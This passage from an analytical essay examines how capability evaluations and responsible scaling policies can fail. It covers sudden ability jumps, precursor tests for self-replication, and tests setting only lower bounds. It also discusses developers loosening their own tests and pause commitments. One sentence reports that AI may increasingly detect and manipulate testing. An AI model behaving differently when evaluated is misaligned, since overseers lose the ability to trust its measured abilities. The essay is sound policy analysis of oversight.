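An ability might also jump between tests instead of growing steadily, even if the model itself doesn't change. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type on one cyber benchmark. When another team gave it a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. SecureBio makes a related point about usefulness, noting that coding agents spread very quickly once they were good enough for many real jobs, although their benchmark scores had been rising predictably.

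The best reply is to test each model before release and to test older models again when better tools appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough testing could catch a sudden new ability that is open to misuse, and the developer could then add safeguards or keep the model private. Those steps don't help with a model that anyone can already download or that somebody steals. Testing before release also comes too late if a model is dangerous during training or when its developer uses it.

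Other objections concern *precursor abilities*, weaker or simpler abilities that designers expect to appear before the dangerous one. Christiano described a test for them from Anthropic's first policy, which checked under controlled conditions for early signs that a model could replicate itself. He expected models to pass this test before they could greatly speed up AI research or cause most kinds of catastrophe, so a pass would be a warning.

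Barnett and Thiergart call it unjustifiable to expect that tests will catch a precursor before the dangerous ability appears. The two might appear too close together for a test to be run in between, or one improvement might produce both at once. For instance, better image recognition might suddenly let a model spot a failed experiment in a photograph, which was supposed to be the warning sign, and guide a beginner through the rest of the work. A model with most of the parts of a dangerous ability might even pick up the missing one from material a user gives it.

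Revising the tests partly answers this, because designers can check the expected order against each new generation of models. If models pass the precursor test years before any trial finds uplift, the warning comes too early to be useful. If they pass it only when a trial finds uplift, the test gives no advance warning and designers should replace it. A limit evaluation doesn't depend on the order, since it tests something close to the danger itself. But the next model may not gain its abilities in the same order as past models did. Christiano put the probability that the trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy would come before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", which is encouraging but still leaves an uncomfortable chance that it wouldn't.

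Revising a test also can't make a model's failure on it proof that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests set only a lower bound on ability, and this remains true however often a test is revised. Better elicitation raises that bound and makes a large hidden ability less likely, but it doesn't show how much ability remains undiscovered. Models may also recognize tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic warned in its July 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

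Some critics argue that AI ability has no general scale, so it makes no sense to speak of systems getting "closer" to danger. For example, language models could write decent essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word, an order no one would expect from a scale based on people. This is a good objection to setting safeguards by a model's overall intelligence. It is a weaker objection to testing particular steps, because a developer can find out whether a model chooses the right laboratory materials without placing it on a general scale.

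A general scale might not make warnings more reliable. If all abilities rose together, the dangerous ones could arrive together, leaving less time between the first sign and the worst outcome. If abilities rise separately, one dangerous ability may appear well before the others and give people time to react, but designers then need a separate test for each.

### Who gets to change the test

Developers have a reason to revise tests in their own favor. METR proposed in 2023 that companies shouldn't change their policies in a rushed or opaque way, and Christiano wanted effective independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy. Both concerns proved relevant in 2026, when Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July. The version that made CB-2 harder to reach took effect on 26 May, and Mythos 5, which the old wording might have covered, came out in June.

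The February version made a bigger change by dropping the commitment to pause, regardless of what competitors did, whenever safeguards fell short. One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's published safety goals are now "no hard commitments".

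Karnofsky replies that he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that the old commitments were distorting Anthropic's judgment of risk. If crossing a threshold means stopping for years, the people who assess the model have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. He thinks they can be more honest when less depends on their answer.

He is probably right about the incentive, but having someone else make the assessment could also address it. And experience is a much better reason to change what a test measures than to change what happens when a model fails to meet a safety standard. A trial may show that a virology exam is a poor proxy, but it can't show that a company should continue without safeguards it once considered necessary. Anthropic's main argument for dropping the commitment was that pausing alone could let less careful competitors set the pace,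 which may be correct but has nothing to do with the quality of the tests.

There is now somewhat more outside control. Anthropic publishes the changes between versions, and its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of updates, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But a review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company withholds important parts of the report, so a disputed judgment about CB-2 alone doesn't require one.

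Developers could also make revisions easier to check by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while. SecureBio points out that this overlap preserves a continuous record of ability even as individual benchmarks stop being useful. Readers could also see which models the old test would have flagged and the new one clears, which would expose revisions that suit the developer.

It would also help if stricter tests took effect at once and looser ones only after the next major release. Under this rule, Anthropic would have judged Mythos 5 by the April wording of CB-2 and might have had to say that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the July policy, the main response to a crossing is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses in biology and chemistry. Anthropic had already done something similar for Fable 5, so the rule would have added little burden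 in this case. The burden would be greater when the old test was clearly faulty, because a developer would have to keep responding to a known false alarm for one more release.
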